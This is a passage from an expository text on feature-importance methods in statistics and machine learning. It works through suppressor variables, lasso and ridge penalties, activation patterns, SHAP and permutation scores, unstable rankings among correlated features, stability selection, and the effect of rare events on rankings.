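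Raskutti and colleagues also compared 12 methods on 461 tumour samples with 300 molecular features, where the task was to tell ductal from lobular tumours. The lasso ranked one small RNA molecule highly, but changing it barely altered the average prediction of a random forest. The forest's predictions shifted quickly as the protein beta-catenin changed, but a test for conditional association did not select that protein. They attribute such disagreements to the methods targeting different notions of importance. That is probably part of the explanation, but the lasso and the forest are different models, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models.

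### What penalties do to a suppressor

The weights of 1 and −1 come from a fit with no penalty. Now suppose an analyst fits a lasso to the unscaled features. While both features remain in the model, the solution is

β₁ = 1 − 2λ and β₂ = −1 + 3λ

At λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.8 and −0.7. The weight on x₂ reaches zero at λ = 1/3 and stays at zero for every larger λ.

| λ | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Squared error | Added when x₁ permuted | Added when x₂ permuted |
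|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.05 | 2.72 | 1.12 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0 |

The data are the same in every row, but the answer to "does the model rely on x₂?" changes from yes to no. Both answers are correct because each row describes a different model. We learn little about the data from the lasso's deletion of x₂, because the feature's conditional association with the outcome is as strong at λ = 1/3 as at λ = 0. The λ at which x₂ drops out also depends on scaling, and is about 0.29 if the analyst standardises the features first. Ridge regression never deletes x₂, and gives weights of 0.4 and −0.2 at λ = 1.

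Choosing the lasso penalty λ by cross-validation tends to keep suppressors, because they improve prediction by definition. In this example, the best-predicting λ is 0, which leaves the suppressor at full weight. A penalty strong enough to remove the suppressor would predict worse, so cross-validation would not select it.

### Haufe's argument and activation patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers about this problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. These researchers often train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart from many measurements of brain activity, then map the weights and treat the large ones as the places where the brain process occurs. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such a map to decide where to cut.

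They argue that a weight must both amplify the signal and cancel noise, and that we can't tell from the weight alone how much of it serves each purpose. A measurement with no signal may get a large weight, and one with a lot of signal may get a small weight. The sign of a weight can also mislead. In the two-feature example, they say we can infer from two nonzero weights only that at least one of the features contains the signal.

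In one of their examples, the best classifier gives a feature with no signal twice the weight of the informative feature. This is partly due to units, since the feature with no signal varies much less. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation changes the informative feature's weight from 1 to about 1.8 and the other's from 2 to about 0.8, which puts the informative feature first. With two features and a least-squares fit, the standardised weight of a pure suppressor is always the other feature's standardised weight times the correlation between the two features, with the sign reversed, so the suppressor can never rank first.

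With three features, a suppressor can rank first. Suppose two tests each measure z + η plus their own independent noise with variance 1, and a third measures only η. The best linear model gives the first two weights of 1/3 each and the third a weight of −2/3. After standardising, the weights are 0.58, 0.58 and −0.67. The suppressor ranks first because the weight on the signal is split between the two informative features, while the suppressor alone cancels η in both.

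Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into what they call an activation pattern. The weights say how to compute a prediction from the features. The pattern reverses this and says how strongly the prediction shows up in each feature. Write the model's prediction as ŝ, with all variables centred on zero, and suppose that each feature is a multiple of the prediction plus a remainder:

xⱼ = aⱼŝ + εⱼ

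where the remainder εⱼ is uncorrelated with ŝ. Multiplying both sides by ŝ and averaging over the records removes the remainder and leaves

covariance of xⱼ and ŝ = aⱼ × (variance of ŝ)

So aⱼ is the covariance divided by the variance, which is the slope from regressing the feature on the prediction. Since the prediction is a weighted sum of the features, the whole pattern can be written as

a = Σw / (variance of ŝ)

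where w is the list of weights and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the features. In the suppressor example, the variances are 2 and 1 and the covariance is 1. The first entry is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and the second is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The variance of the prediction is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which matches where the signal is.

To test the method, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 records and 64 measurements arranged in a square grid. They placed a signal in the two left corners and a strong disturbance in the two upper corners. They fitted logistic models and measured how well the weights correlated with the signal's true location. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. For the activation patterns, it was between 0.96 and 0.99. All three sets of weights had large values in the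 upper right corner, which contained only the disturbance.

They conclude that regularisation cannot make weights interpretable in this sense. Their results seem to support a slightly weaker conclusion, since both penalties brought the weights closer to the truth, but not close enough to trust.

### Patterns of a regularised model

A least-squares model's errors are uncorrelated with every feature, so each feature has the same covariance with the prediction as with the outcome. As Haufe and colleagues point out, an analyst could therefore get all the information in such a model's pattern by computing each feature's covariance with the outcome, without fitting a model.

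They note that this equivalence is not exact for regularised models, and in the suppressor example the gap can be large. For a lasso, the covariance of each remaining feature with the prediction equals its covariance with the outcome, minus λ if its weight is positive or plus λ if it is negative. At λ = 0.1, the covariances with the prediction are 0.9 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, instead of 1 and 0. At λ = 1/3, where the lasso has just deleted x₂, they are 0.67 and 0.33. The pattern therefore gives x₂ half the score of x₁, even though x₂ has no weight in the model and no correlation with the outcome.

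This happens because the prediction is now a third of x₁, which still contains the disturbance. The pattern correctly shows that the model's predictions are related to η. Haufe and colleagues warn that noise left in a prediction will appear in the pattern, and advise checking the model's accuracy before interpreting the pattern. For a heavily penalised lasso, an analyst who wants to know which features are associated with the outcome should measure those associations directly.

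### How other importance scores treat suppressors

Two later papers tested whether other popular scores have the same problem as weights. The benchmark by Wilming and colleagues used the same kind of 64-pixel grid and unpenalised logistic models. They scored each method by how well it separated pixels associated with the outcome from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Activation patterns came close to 1 when the signal was strong. Permutation scores and LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single case, levelled off at around 0.6. Permutation gave the corner that contained only the disturbance more importance than the corner that contained only the signal.

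*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) then derived formulas for a two-feature classification problem. Permutation, LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots (which show the average prediction at each value of a feature) all give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever its noise is correlated with the other feature's. Activation patterns give it exactly zero, and so does FIRM, which measures how much the average prediction varies across a feature's observed values.

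SHAP can give a suppressor a nonzero contribution even when it uses the version of Shapley values that preserves the statistical links between features and so reflects the data. In the example here, with normally distributed z and η, this version gives x₂ a contribution of x₁/4 − x₂/2. Revealing x₂ first doesn't change the expected prediction, but revealing it after x₁ does, and SHAP averages the two cases. The mean absolute contributions are 0.63 for x₁ and 0.28 for x₂, compared with 1.13 and 0.80 in the version that breaks the links. Preserving the links shrinks the suppressor's share but does not remove it, because the score mixes marginal and conditional association.

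These papers show that common importance scores can highlight features with no marginal association with the outcome, but it is less clear that this makes the scores wrong. The benchmark counts a method as correct when it finds pixels associated with the outcome, so a method that perfectly identified which pixels affect the model's output would score badly. An unpenalised logistic model typically has nonzero weights on nearly all 64 pixels, so changing any of those pixels changes its output.

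### Does the model use the suppressor?

The natural reply to Haufe and colleagues is that the model does use x₂. Its formula contains x₂, its output changes when x₂ changes, and its error increases when x₂ is missing or wrong. Wilming and colleagues accept this in their benchmark paper. They define one set of features that influence the model, here x₁ and x₂, and another set of features associated with the outcome, here only x₁. They use the second set as their standard because they think people told that a feature is important will assume it is related to the outcome.

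In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues question whether it makes sense to say that a model "uses" a suppressor. In one of their examples, the model cancels the disturbance so completely that its output is statistically independent of the suppressor. They add that intervening on the suppressor would not change the output.

Whether that is true depends on where the intervention happens. If the disturbance grows, both blood tests register the change and it cancels out. But if a fault makes the second instrument read one unit too high, the first reading stays the same and every prediction is one unit too low. A hospital engineer checking which instruments the model depends on needs to know about x₂, so an explanation that scored it zero would be dangerous.

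A model can also have one kind of independence without the other when x₂ is a protected attribute such as sex. Raskutti and colleagues show that different definitions of fairness correspond to different notions of importance. Demographic parity requires the predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute. Individual fairness, in their interpretation, requires that changing the attribute alone should not change the prediction. The model x₁ − x₂ satisfies demographic parity but violates individual fairness. If a regulator makes the developer delete x₂ and refit, the new model is half of x₁. This removes the functional reliance on the attribute, but the predictions now depend on it statistically, with a correlation of 0.71.

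Haufe and colleagues argue that the usual purposes of explanation all require a highlighted feature to be associated with the outcome. These purposes include checking a model against expert knowledge, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to intervene on. The requirement is reasonable for a scientist looking for markers of a disease, but it is too strict for someone checking how a model behaves, as the example of the faulty instrument shows. It is also too weak for choosing interventions, because x₁ is associated with the outcome, yet changing x₁ would do nothing for the patient.

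In the coin example, neither coin is associated with the outcome by itself, so under this requirement a method must not highlight either coin, even if the model predicts perfectly by combining them. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a linear problem and a definition that considers one feature at a time, and that more complex settings need clearer definitions.

Haufe and colleagues show that a large weight or permutation score is not evidence that a feature, taken by itself, is associated with the outcome. This does not mean that the model doesn't rely on the feature, or that the weight carries no information about the data. If the linear model is correct and no feature is redundant, a nonzero least-squares weight does show a conditional association. x₂ has one, because the meaning of a patient's first reading depends on the second. The reply that the model uses x₂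 is correct about functional and loss-based reliance, but it does not support listing x₂ as a marker of the disease.

### UniLasso

Another response is to change the model so that its weights are less likely to surprise readers. One example is UniLasso, a variant of the lasso that Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in 2025. It first regresses the outcome on each feature separately. For each record, it computes every one-feature model's prediction using a fit that leaves that record out. It then runs a lasso with these predictions as inputs and allows only positive or zero weights. A feature's final coefficient is its slope in the one-feature model times its lasso weight, so it either has the same sign as that slope or is zero.

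In scikit-learn's wage data, where older people tend to earn more but age has a negative coefficient, UniLasso could give age a positive coefficient or drop it, but not give it a negative one. In the suppressor example, the slope of x₂ by itself is zero, so no weight in the second step can bring it into the model. With a finite sample, the slope would be a small number with a random sign. If it were −0.02, the second step would need a weight of 50 to restore the ideal coefficient of −1, and the penalty discourages such a large weight.

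UniLasso's ranking would therefore usually contain only x₁, which agrees with marginal association. With little or no penalty, the model would predict half of x₁ and have a squared error of 0.5, whereas the model with the suppressor has no error. The extra error may be acceptable for finding markers of the disease, but hardly for diagnosing patients. UniLasso also doesn't help explain an already deployed model, because it avoids the suppressor by fitting a different model.

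## Correlated features and equally good models

The suppressor example used exact variances and correlations, but an analyst has only sample estimates. When two features carry nearly the same information, a small error in those estimates can reverse their ranking, even though the two resulting models predict almost equally well.

### Two nearly identical features

Suppose two standardised blood tests, x₁ and x₂, correlate at 0.95. In sample A, x₁ correlates with a standardised outcome at 0.52 and x₂ at 0.50. In sample B, the two values are swapped. An analyst fits a lasso with λ = 0.15 to each sample.

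With only x₁ in the model, soft-thresholding gives it a coefficient of 0.52 − 0.15 = 0.37 in sample A. That coefficient accounts for 0.95 × 0.37 = 0.3515 of the correlation between x₂ and the outcome. The remaining 0.1485 is just under the threshold of 0.15, so x₂ stays at zero. In sample B, the same steps leave x₁ at zero instead.

| Method | Sample A (x₁, x₂) | Sample B (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
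| Least squares | 0.46, 0.06 | 0.06, 0.46 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.05 | 0.44, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.44 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.15 | 0.37, 0 | 0, 0.37 |
| Elastic net, λ = 0.15, α = 0.5 | 0.29, 0.13 | 0.13, 0.29 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.15 | 0.29, 0.19 | 0.19, 0.29 |

A gap of 0.02 between the two correlations is ordinary sampling error with 200 records. If both features have a true correlation of 0.51 with the outcome and all the variables are normally distributed, the standard error of the gap is about 0.019, so roughly three samples in ten would show a gap of 0.02 or more in either direction.

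Whether the lasso deletes a feature also depends on λ. In sample A, the lasso leaves out x₂ when 0.50 − 0.95 × (0.52 − λ) ≤ λ, which simplifies to λ ≥ 0.12. At smaller values of λ, it keeps both features.

Ridge keeps both features at every λ, but its ranking reverses between the samples too. In this example, every method in the table puts the feature with the higher sample correlation first, so the ridge ranking reverses exactly when the lasso ranking does. Ridge only makes the reversal less dramatic. The reason is easiest to see from the sum and the difference of the two ridge coefficients, where c₁ and c₂ are the correlations with the outcome and ρ is the correlation between the features:

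- β₁ + β₂ = (c₁ + c₂) / (1 + ρ + λ)
- β₁ − β₂ = (c₁ − c₂) / (1 − ρ + λ)

With no penalty, the divisor for the difference between the two weights is only 0.05, so least squares turns a gap of 0.02 into a difference of 0.40. Ridge with λ = 0.15 raises the divisor to 0.20 and cuts the difference to 0.10. The divisor for the sum of the weights is about 2 in both cases. The data therefore determine the total weight on the two features quite well, but only weakly determine how it is split between them.

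### Models with almost the same error

In sample A, the lasso's weights of (0.37, 0) have a squared error of 0.752, and the reversed weights, (0, 0.37), have a squared error of 0.767. Always predicting the average would have an error of 1 on this scale. If the true correlations are equal, the two models are equally accurate on new patients.

Statisticians call a collection of models that predict about equally well a Rashomon set. In sample A, the models in this set have widely different weights. The least-squares weights, (0.46, 0.06), give the lowest error of any linear model, 0.729. The weights (0.19, 0.33) and (0.73, −0.21) both have errors only 1% higher, but the former rank x₂ first and the latter give it a negative weight. All three pairs of weights add up to 0.52.

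Different kinds of model can also predict equally well. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, predicted the logarithm of house values from 150 features in the 2011 American Housing Survey. On homes held back for testing, a lasso explained 43.3% of the variation and boosted trees 43.8%. The difference in squared error was 0.005, with a standard error of 0.025 on each estimate. An analyst therefore can't use accuracy to choose between the two models' feature rankings.

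### Selections from different samples

Mullainathan and Spiess used the same housing data to test how much the lasso's choice of features depends on the sample. They chose λ once, by fitting models to a random tenth of the 51,808 homes and comparing their predictions on the rest. They then divided all the homes into ten non-overlapping parts and fitted a lasso with that λ to each part. The fits kept different sets of features.

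All ten fits used the same λ, so the instability came from the samples and not from cross-validation. The samples were not tiny either, at about 5,200 homes each. According to Mullainathan and Spiess, prediction work also tends to produce correlated features. They usually include coarse versions of features that are already in the data, such as the census region as well as the state, because a penalised model can then predict well with fewer coefficients. This is sensible for prediction, but it gives the lasso more near-duplicates to choose between.

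The problem is worse when there are far more features than records. Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The influence of feature selection methods on accuracy, stability and interpretability*, compared 32 ways of choosing a gene signature, a short list of genes that predicts whether a patient's breast cancer will spread. They applied each method to four datasets of 125 to 286 patients, choosing 100 of 12,065 genes each time. To measure stability, they split a dataset in half, chose a signature from each half and counted the shared genes.

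The lasso's signatures were not clearly more stable than random lists, and two random lists of 100 genes would share fewer than one gene on average. The elastic net was not significantly more stable than the lasso, although its designers intended it to keep groups of correlated features together. Haury and colleagues tried only one mixture of the lasso and ridge penalties, so a mixture closer to ridge might have been more stable.

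Predictive accuracy did little to reveal this. Haury and colleagues measured it by the chance that a model ranks a random patient who relapsed above a random patient who didn't, which is 0.5 for guessing. A simple classifier scored 0.63 with the genes the lasso selected and 0.62 with random genes. Many different lists of 100 genes predict relapse about equally well, so a list's ability to predict it is weak evidence that its genes are special.

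The t-test, which scores each gene separately by how much its average level differs between the two groups of patients, was the most accurate method and was clearly more stable than random selection. The example of the two blood tests illustrates a likely reason. Scoring each blood test separately gives both nearly the same value, so both make the list in either sample, even if their order changes, whereas the lasso may keep only one.

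Stability alone is not enough, though. Two other methods in the comparison chose very stable lists that predicted worse than random genes. Haury and colleagues found that these methods favoured genes with low activity, regardless of which patients relapsed. They also found that signatures from halves of one dataset agreed about as little as signatures from different datasets, which suggests that the instability came mainly from the small number of patients rather than from differences between hospitals or laboratories.

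### Oscillating weights

More data does not always make the weights easier to interpret. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits linear models to two physics datasets with many related features. In the first, the models predict the temperature below which each of 21,263 superconductors loses its electrical resistance. The 81 features include ten statistical summaries of each of eight properties, such as the mean, geometric mean and range of the atomic masses. In the second, the models predict how far each of 40,000 simulated particles moves in a glass-forming liquid. The 60 features are six local properties, each averaged over ten different distances.

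They fitted each model by least squares to 500 bootstrap samples, drawn from the data with replacement. With ten records per feature, many weights varied between samples by at least their average size. With 200 records per feature, the weights were much steadier, but neighbouring features still had large weights with opposite signs. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass had weights with opposite signs, although the two are strongly correlated and both correlate with the outcome in the same direction. Overfitting does not explain this, because the model for the superconductor data explained 73.8% of the variation in the training records and 73.5% in the test records.

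Sharma and colleagues measure redundancy with the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features can predict. The variance of a least-squares weight is proportional to this factor divided by the number of records. For the two blood tests, R² is 0.95² and the factor is about 10, so the standard errors are about three times what they would be if the tests were uncorrelated. One summary of atomic radius had a factor of around 10,000, which makes the standard error about 100 times larger, yet it had one of the largest weights in the model.

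Large samples reduce random variation in the weights, but they do not remove the opposite signs, because least squares also magnifies small real differences. If the true correlations of the blood tests with the outcome were 0.52 and 0.45, the weights would be 0.95 and −0.45 even with unlimited data. Sharma and colleagues consider weights like these physically inconsistent, since similar quantities should have similar effects. But the negative weight, like the negative coefficient on age in the wage model, can correctly describe a conditional association.

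A ridge penalty of 0.1 made the weights much steadier and removed most of the oscillation, and the predictions were good. The signs of the weights then tended to match each feature's simple correlation with the outcome. This is partly because the ridge weights are approximately the simple correlations divided by λ when λ is very large. Increasing the penalty therefore moves the ranking from conditional towards marginal association, and the weights are steadier partly because of this change in what they measure.

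This is also why the best λ for prediction need not be the best for interpretation. In sample A, ridge gives weights of 0.43 and 0.09 at λ = 0.01, and 0.32 and 0.18 at λ = 0.1. The ratio between them falls from 4.6 to 1.7, while the squared error rises only from 0.729 to 0.732. Cross-validation would choose between these models by this small difference in error, which is unrelated to whether x₁ is more than four times as important as x₂ or less than twice. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, and advise caution in interpreting ridge weights too.

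### The attribution impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no better ranking method can remove this problem. Their paper is a preprint by independent researchers. It considers any importance score, such as the mean absolute SHAP value, and writes φⱼ(f) for the score of feature j in model f. They want a ranking to meet three conditions:

- Faithful: if φⱼ(f) is greater than φₖ(f), the ranking puts j above k.
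- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the collection.
- Complete: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other.

They assume that for any two features j and k in the same correlated group, some model f scores j above k and another model f′ scores k above j. They call this the Rashomon property. The two lassos with weights (0.37, 0) and (0, 0.37) are an example.

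Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it puts either j above k or k above j. If it puts j above k, then because it is stable, it does so for f′ as well. But f′ scores k above j, so a faithful ranking must put k above j, which is a contradiction. If it puts k above j, the same argument applies with f in place of f′. So no ranking meets all three conditions.

Caraker and colleagues summarise the result as a choice of two conditions out of three, but their definitions don't quite support this. A ranking that is faithful to both f and f′ and stays the same must put j above k and k above j, which is a contradiction even without requiring completeness. Reporting a tie doesn't avoid this, because their definition of faithfulness requires the ranking to put j above k when f does. The trade-off holds if "faithful" means only that the ranking never reverses the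 model's order. Ties are then allowed, and the contradiction arises only if the ranking must also be complete.

They also checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof is short, so the more important question is when the Rashomon property holds. They show that it holds if the features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. Correlation between the features is not enough. If the blood tests' true correlations with the outcome were 0.52 and 0.50, a sample of 20,000 records would almost always put them in the right order, because the gap would be about ten standard errors. The ranking would then be stable across new samples even though the two tests correlate with each other at 0.95. A model with the opposite order and nearly the same error would still exist, but fitting the lasso would hardly ever produce it.

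Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, retraining boosted trees with different random seeds and comparing the SHAP rankings. They report unstable rankings in 68% of the datasets. They regard this as a lower bound because the survey had a statistical power of only 32% at its 10% threshold and would therefore miss many unstable cases. The survey covered only boosted trees, so it doesn't show how often lasso rankings are unstable. In an appendix, they add that class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other, amplifies the instability. This is plausible because having few events increases sampling error.

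### Is the lasso's imbalance infinite?

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unevenly different kinds of model score correlated features, by dividing the highest score in a group by another feature's score. They say this ratio is infinite for the lasso at any correlation above zero, because the penalty selects exactly one feature from each correlated group.

The two-feature calculation shows that this is wrong as a general claim. At λ = 0.15 in sample A, the ratio is indeed infinite, since x₂ has a coefficient of zero. At λ = 0.10 the ratio is 40, and at λ = 0.05 it is 12. If both sample correlations were exactly 0.51, the lasso would give the features equal coefficients at every λ below 0.51, for a ratio of 1. More generally, when the features are positively correlated and x₁ has the higher positive correlation with the outcome, the lasso deletes x₂ only if

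λ ≥ (c₂ − ρc₁) / (1 − ρ)

When the features correlate at 0.5 instead of 0.95, this threshold rises from 0.12 to 0.48. At λ = 0.15, the coefficients are then 0.26 and 0.22, so the lasso gives the two features almost equal weight.

Their formula for boosted trees also overestimates the imbalance. At a correlation of 0.95, it predicts a ratio of about 10, but the ratio in their own simulations was between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth. They describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. This doesn't affect the impossibility theorem, which requires only that two models rank the features in opposite orders, regardless of the size of the difference.

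### Ties, averages and groups

If the data don't determine the order of two features, a ranking can report them as tied. Caraker and colleagues tested a version of this on simulated data with ten features in two correlated groups. Rankings from single models reversed the order of a pair in 16% to 19% of comparisons. A method that left features tied when their confidence intervals overlapped lowered the reversal rate to between 0.2% and 3.1%, but it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs. It reported the rest as ties, which is correct if the features are interchangeable.

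Averaging scores over many models makes the ranking more stable. Caraker and colleagues recommend training 25 or more models with different random seeds, averaging each feature's SHAP score, and reporting two features as tied when the average difference between their scores is less than 1.96 standard errors. In the simulation, averaging over 25 models cut reversals to between 3% and 4%. Some pairs need many more models. For two measurements of tumour cells in a breast cancer dataset, the order still reversed 29.8% of the time with averages over 25 models. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that 25 models bring the rate below 1%.

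This method has to be adapted for the lasso, because refitting a lasso to the same records with the same λ gives the same coefficients whatever the seed. The analyst has to vary the records instead, for example with bootstrap samples. But bootstrap samples from sample A tend to reproduce its gap of 0.02. With enough of them, the standard error of the average gap becomes tiny and the test ranks x₁ above x₂, although a fresh sample of patients might well reverse the order. The test then shows only that the lasso ranks x₁ higher on these records. To learn about patients in general, the analyst should use the standard deviation of the gap across bootstrap samples rather than the standard error of its average.

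Ranking groups of features also avoids the problem. The lasso gives the two blood tests a total weight of 0.37 in both samples, so "kidney tests" could have a stable rank even though neither test does. Adding weights makes sense only if the features are on the same scale and measure the same thing. Otherwise the analyst can permute the group together or refit the model without it. Either way, the analyst has to decide which features belong together, which is easy at a correlation of 0.95 but much less clear at 0.6.

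Grouping features doesn't always restore agreement. Haury and colleagues tested whether unstable gene lists point to the same biological processes by comparing the processes over-represented in each list instead of the genes. The results were much the same as for genes, and only the methods that score genes one at a time were significantly more stable than random lists.

### When the lasso selects the right features

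The blood tests are hard to rank because the sample is small. With some other patterns of correlation, the lasso selects the wrong features even with unlimited data. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are standardised features, x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, and the outcome is exactly x₁ + x₂. The third feature, x₃, correlates at 0.6 with each of the other two but adds no information once both are known.

Without x₃ in the model, the lasso would shrink the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ from 1 to 1 − λ, leaving λ of each feature's effect unexplained. Because x₃ is correlated with both, its covariance with the unexplained part would be 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ. This is above the threshold of λ, so x₃ enters the model however small λ is. At λ = 0.1, the coefficients are 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07. x₃ has the largest coefficient once λ is above about 0.47, and it is the only feature left from λ = 0.7 until its coefficient reaches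 zero at λ = 1.2.

The irrepresentable condition rules out cases like this. You can check it by regressing each noise feature on all the relevant features, multiplying each coefficient by the sign of that relevant feature's true effect, and adding up the results. The total must be between −1 and 1 for every noise feature. Here it is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. If the outcome were x₁ − x₂ instead, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the condition would hold.

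*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2009) states that the condition is sufficient and almost necessary for the lasso to select exactly the right features as the sample grows, given a suitable λ and effects that are not too small. The condition is hard to check in practice because it depends on which features are relevant and on the signs of their effects, which the analyst is trying to find out. It also guarantees little in small samples. If only one of the two blood tests were relevant, the total would be 0.95 and the condition would hold, but an analyst with 200 records could still pick the wrong test.

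### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann propose choosing features by how often the lasso selects them. The analyst draws a random half of the records, runs the lasso over a range of λ and notes which features it selects at each value. The analyst repeats this about 100 times. A feature's selection frequency at a given λ is the share of half-samples in which the lasso selected it. The method retains the features whose frequency reaches a threshold, such as 90%, at one or more values of λ.

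Meinshausen and Bühlmann used data on 115 bacterial samples and 4,088 genes, where the outcome is vitamin B2 production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes among the samples, so any shuffled gene the lasso selected was a mistake. With λ chosen by cross-validation, the lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked the genes by selection frequency instead, the top four were all unshuffled.

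The method also comes with a limit on the expected number of noise features it selects:

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

Here p is the number of features, q is the average number that the lasso selects from a half-sample over the whole range of λ, and π is the threshold. With 1,000 features, 20 selected on average and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 400 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5.

If the lasso is equally likely to select each noise feature and does no worse than random guessing, the probability that it selects a given noise feature from a half-sample is at most 20/1,000, or 2%. The two halves share no records, so the probability that it selects the feature from both is at most 0.04%. A feature selected from 90% of the halves must be selected from both halves in at least 80% of the splits. Since a noise feature is selected from both halves in at most 0.04% of splits on average,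 the chance that it reaches 80% is at most 0.04/80, or 0.05%. Over 1,000 features, the expected number of noise features that reach 80% is therefore at most 0.5.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that noise features are interchangeable, which correlation can easily violate. Suppose we add 997 unrelated noise features to the example with x₁, x₂ and x₃. With enough records, the lasso selects x₃ from practically every half-sample, so there is at least one false selection, above the formula's limit of 0.5. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that real data may not satisfy the assumption, but report that the limit held up well in their tests.

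Meinshausen and Bühlmann also propose the randomised lasso, which randomly varies the penalty on each feature. Suppose each feature's penalty in the example is doubled with probability one half. When λ is small, x₃ enters only if 0.6 times the sum of the penalties on x₁ and x₂ exceeds its own penalty. This is true for five of the eight equally likely combinations, so the selection frequency of x₃ falls from 100% to about 63%, while x₁ and x₂ stay near 100%. A threshold of 90% now removes x₃. In the bacterial data, the randomised lasso ranked all six real genes ahead of every shuffled one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the method can select the right features even when the irrepresentable condition fails, but their proof does not cover features that are nearly duplicates.

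Stability selection can drop both of two near-duplicate features. If the lasso keeps one of two equivalent blood tests in every half-sample and chooses each half the time, each test has a selection frequency of 50%, and the method drops both. The analyst can instead count how often the lasso keeps at least one of the two, which here is 100%. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's framework allows this because it defines selection frequencies for sets of features as well as single ones, but the analyst has to know which features to group.

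In the gene-signature comparison, signatures based on selection frequency were not significantly more stable than the lasso's own. This does not contradict the error limit, because Haury and colleagues required 100 genes from every method, whereas a high threshold might have selected only a few genes, or none, from such small datasets. Selection frequency is also an odd way to rank features by importance, because a feature with a small but consistent effect can be selected 100% of the time, while one of two interchangeable features with a large effect is selected 50% of the time.

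### When an unstable ranking is still correct

Suppose the hospital deploys the lasso from sample A, with weights of 0.37 on x₁ and 0 on x₂. A list that puts x₁ first and marks x₂ as unused is correct for this model. If the instrument that measures x₂ breaks, no prediction changes, but if the one that measures x₁ breaks, the predictions go wrong. The list is still correct even though the lasso from sample B has the two weights swapped, because the hospital isn't using that model.

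A more stable ranking would be worse for this purpose. Averaging the two lassos gives both blood tests a weight of 0.185, which would lead a hospital engineer to think the software depends on x₂ when it doesn't. Caraker and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining one model from explaining what a class of models learns. For debugging a deployed model, they suggest reporting its own scores alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

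The warning matters to a doctor who reads the list as evidence that x₁ is a better marker of risk than x₂, since another 200 patients could easily reverse the order. It also matters to the engineer once the hospital retrains the model on new admissions, because the new lasso may use x₂ and ignore x₁ while predicting just as well. The engineer would then need a new list.

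## What rare events do to a feature ranking

The blood tests in the previous section swapped ranks because they carried nearly the same information. When the outcome is rare, unrelated features can swap ranks too, because one or two events may determine whether a feature appears to be a strong predictor or a useless one. Penalties and other common remedies for rare events can change the order again.

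### Why the number of events matters

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 people have a rare complication. A yes/no feature is present in 1,000 of the 100,000 people (the carriers) and triples their risk. If r is the risk for everyone else, then 99,000r + 1,000 × 3r = 100, so r is about 0.1% and we expect about 2.9 of the 100 events among the carriers.

The actual number of events among carriers varies by chance, and in about one sample in five it is at most one. Carriers of a feature with no effect would have one event on average, so in those samples the feature that triples the risk appears not to raise it.

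Features with no effect can also appear to raise the risk. An equally rare feature with no effect has three or more events among its carriers about 8% of the time, so if the dataset contains 500 such features, about 40 of them will appear to at least triple the risk. If the real feature has three events in this sample, which is close to its average, about ten of the features with no effect will have four or more and rank above it, and about 30 will tie with it.

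Adding people who didn't have the event hardly helps. The standard error of a feature's log odds ratio is approximately

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Here a and b are the numbers of events among people with and without the feature, and c and d are the numbers of non-events in the same two groups. With three events among people with the feature, the standard error is 0.587, nearly all of it from the 1/a term, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.97 to 9.7. Ten times as many non-events would lower the standard error only to 0.586, but ten times as many events as well would lower it to 0.186. A useless feature would then have an average of ten events among the people with it, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 30.

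*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves a general version of this for logistic regression without a penalty. As the data grow and the event becomes rarer, the variance of the coefficients shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of events, not the number of records. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the result to models whose log-odds are not a weighted sum. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (Huang, Wang and Zhu, 2025) finds the same for tests of whether a feature and an outcome are related.

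In an extreme case, *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) simulated a million records with only two events. The software found no estimate in 110 of 1,000 bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample misses both events about 13.5% of the time, which is probably the main reason.

The percentage of records with an event is a poor guide to whether a ranking is trustworthy. Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction*, classify events that occur in up to 1% of records as extremely rare. But 1% of ten million records is 100,000 events, which is enough to rank many features, while 30% of 40 patients is only 12 events.

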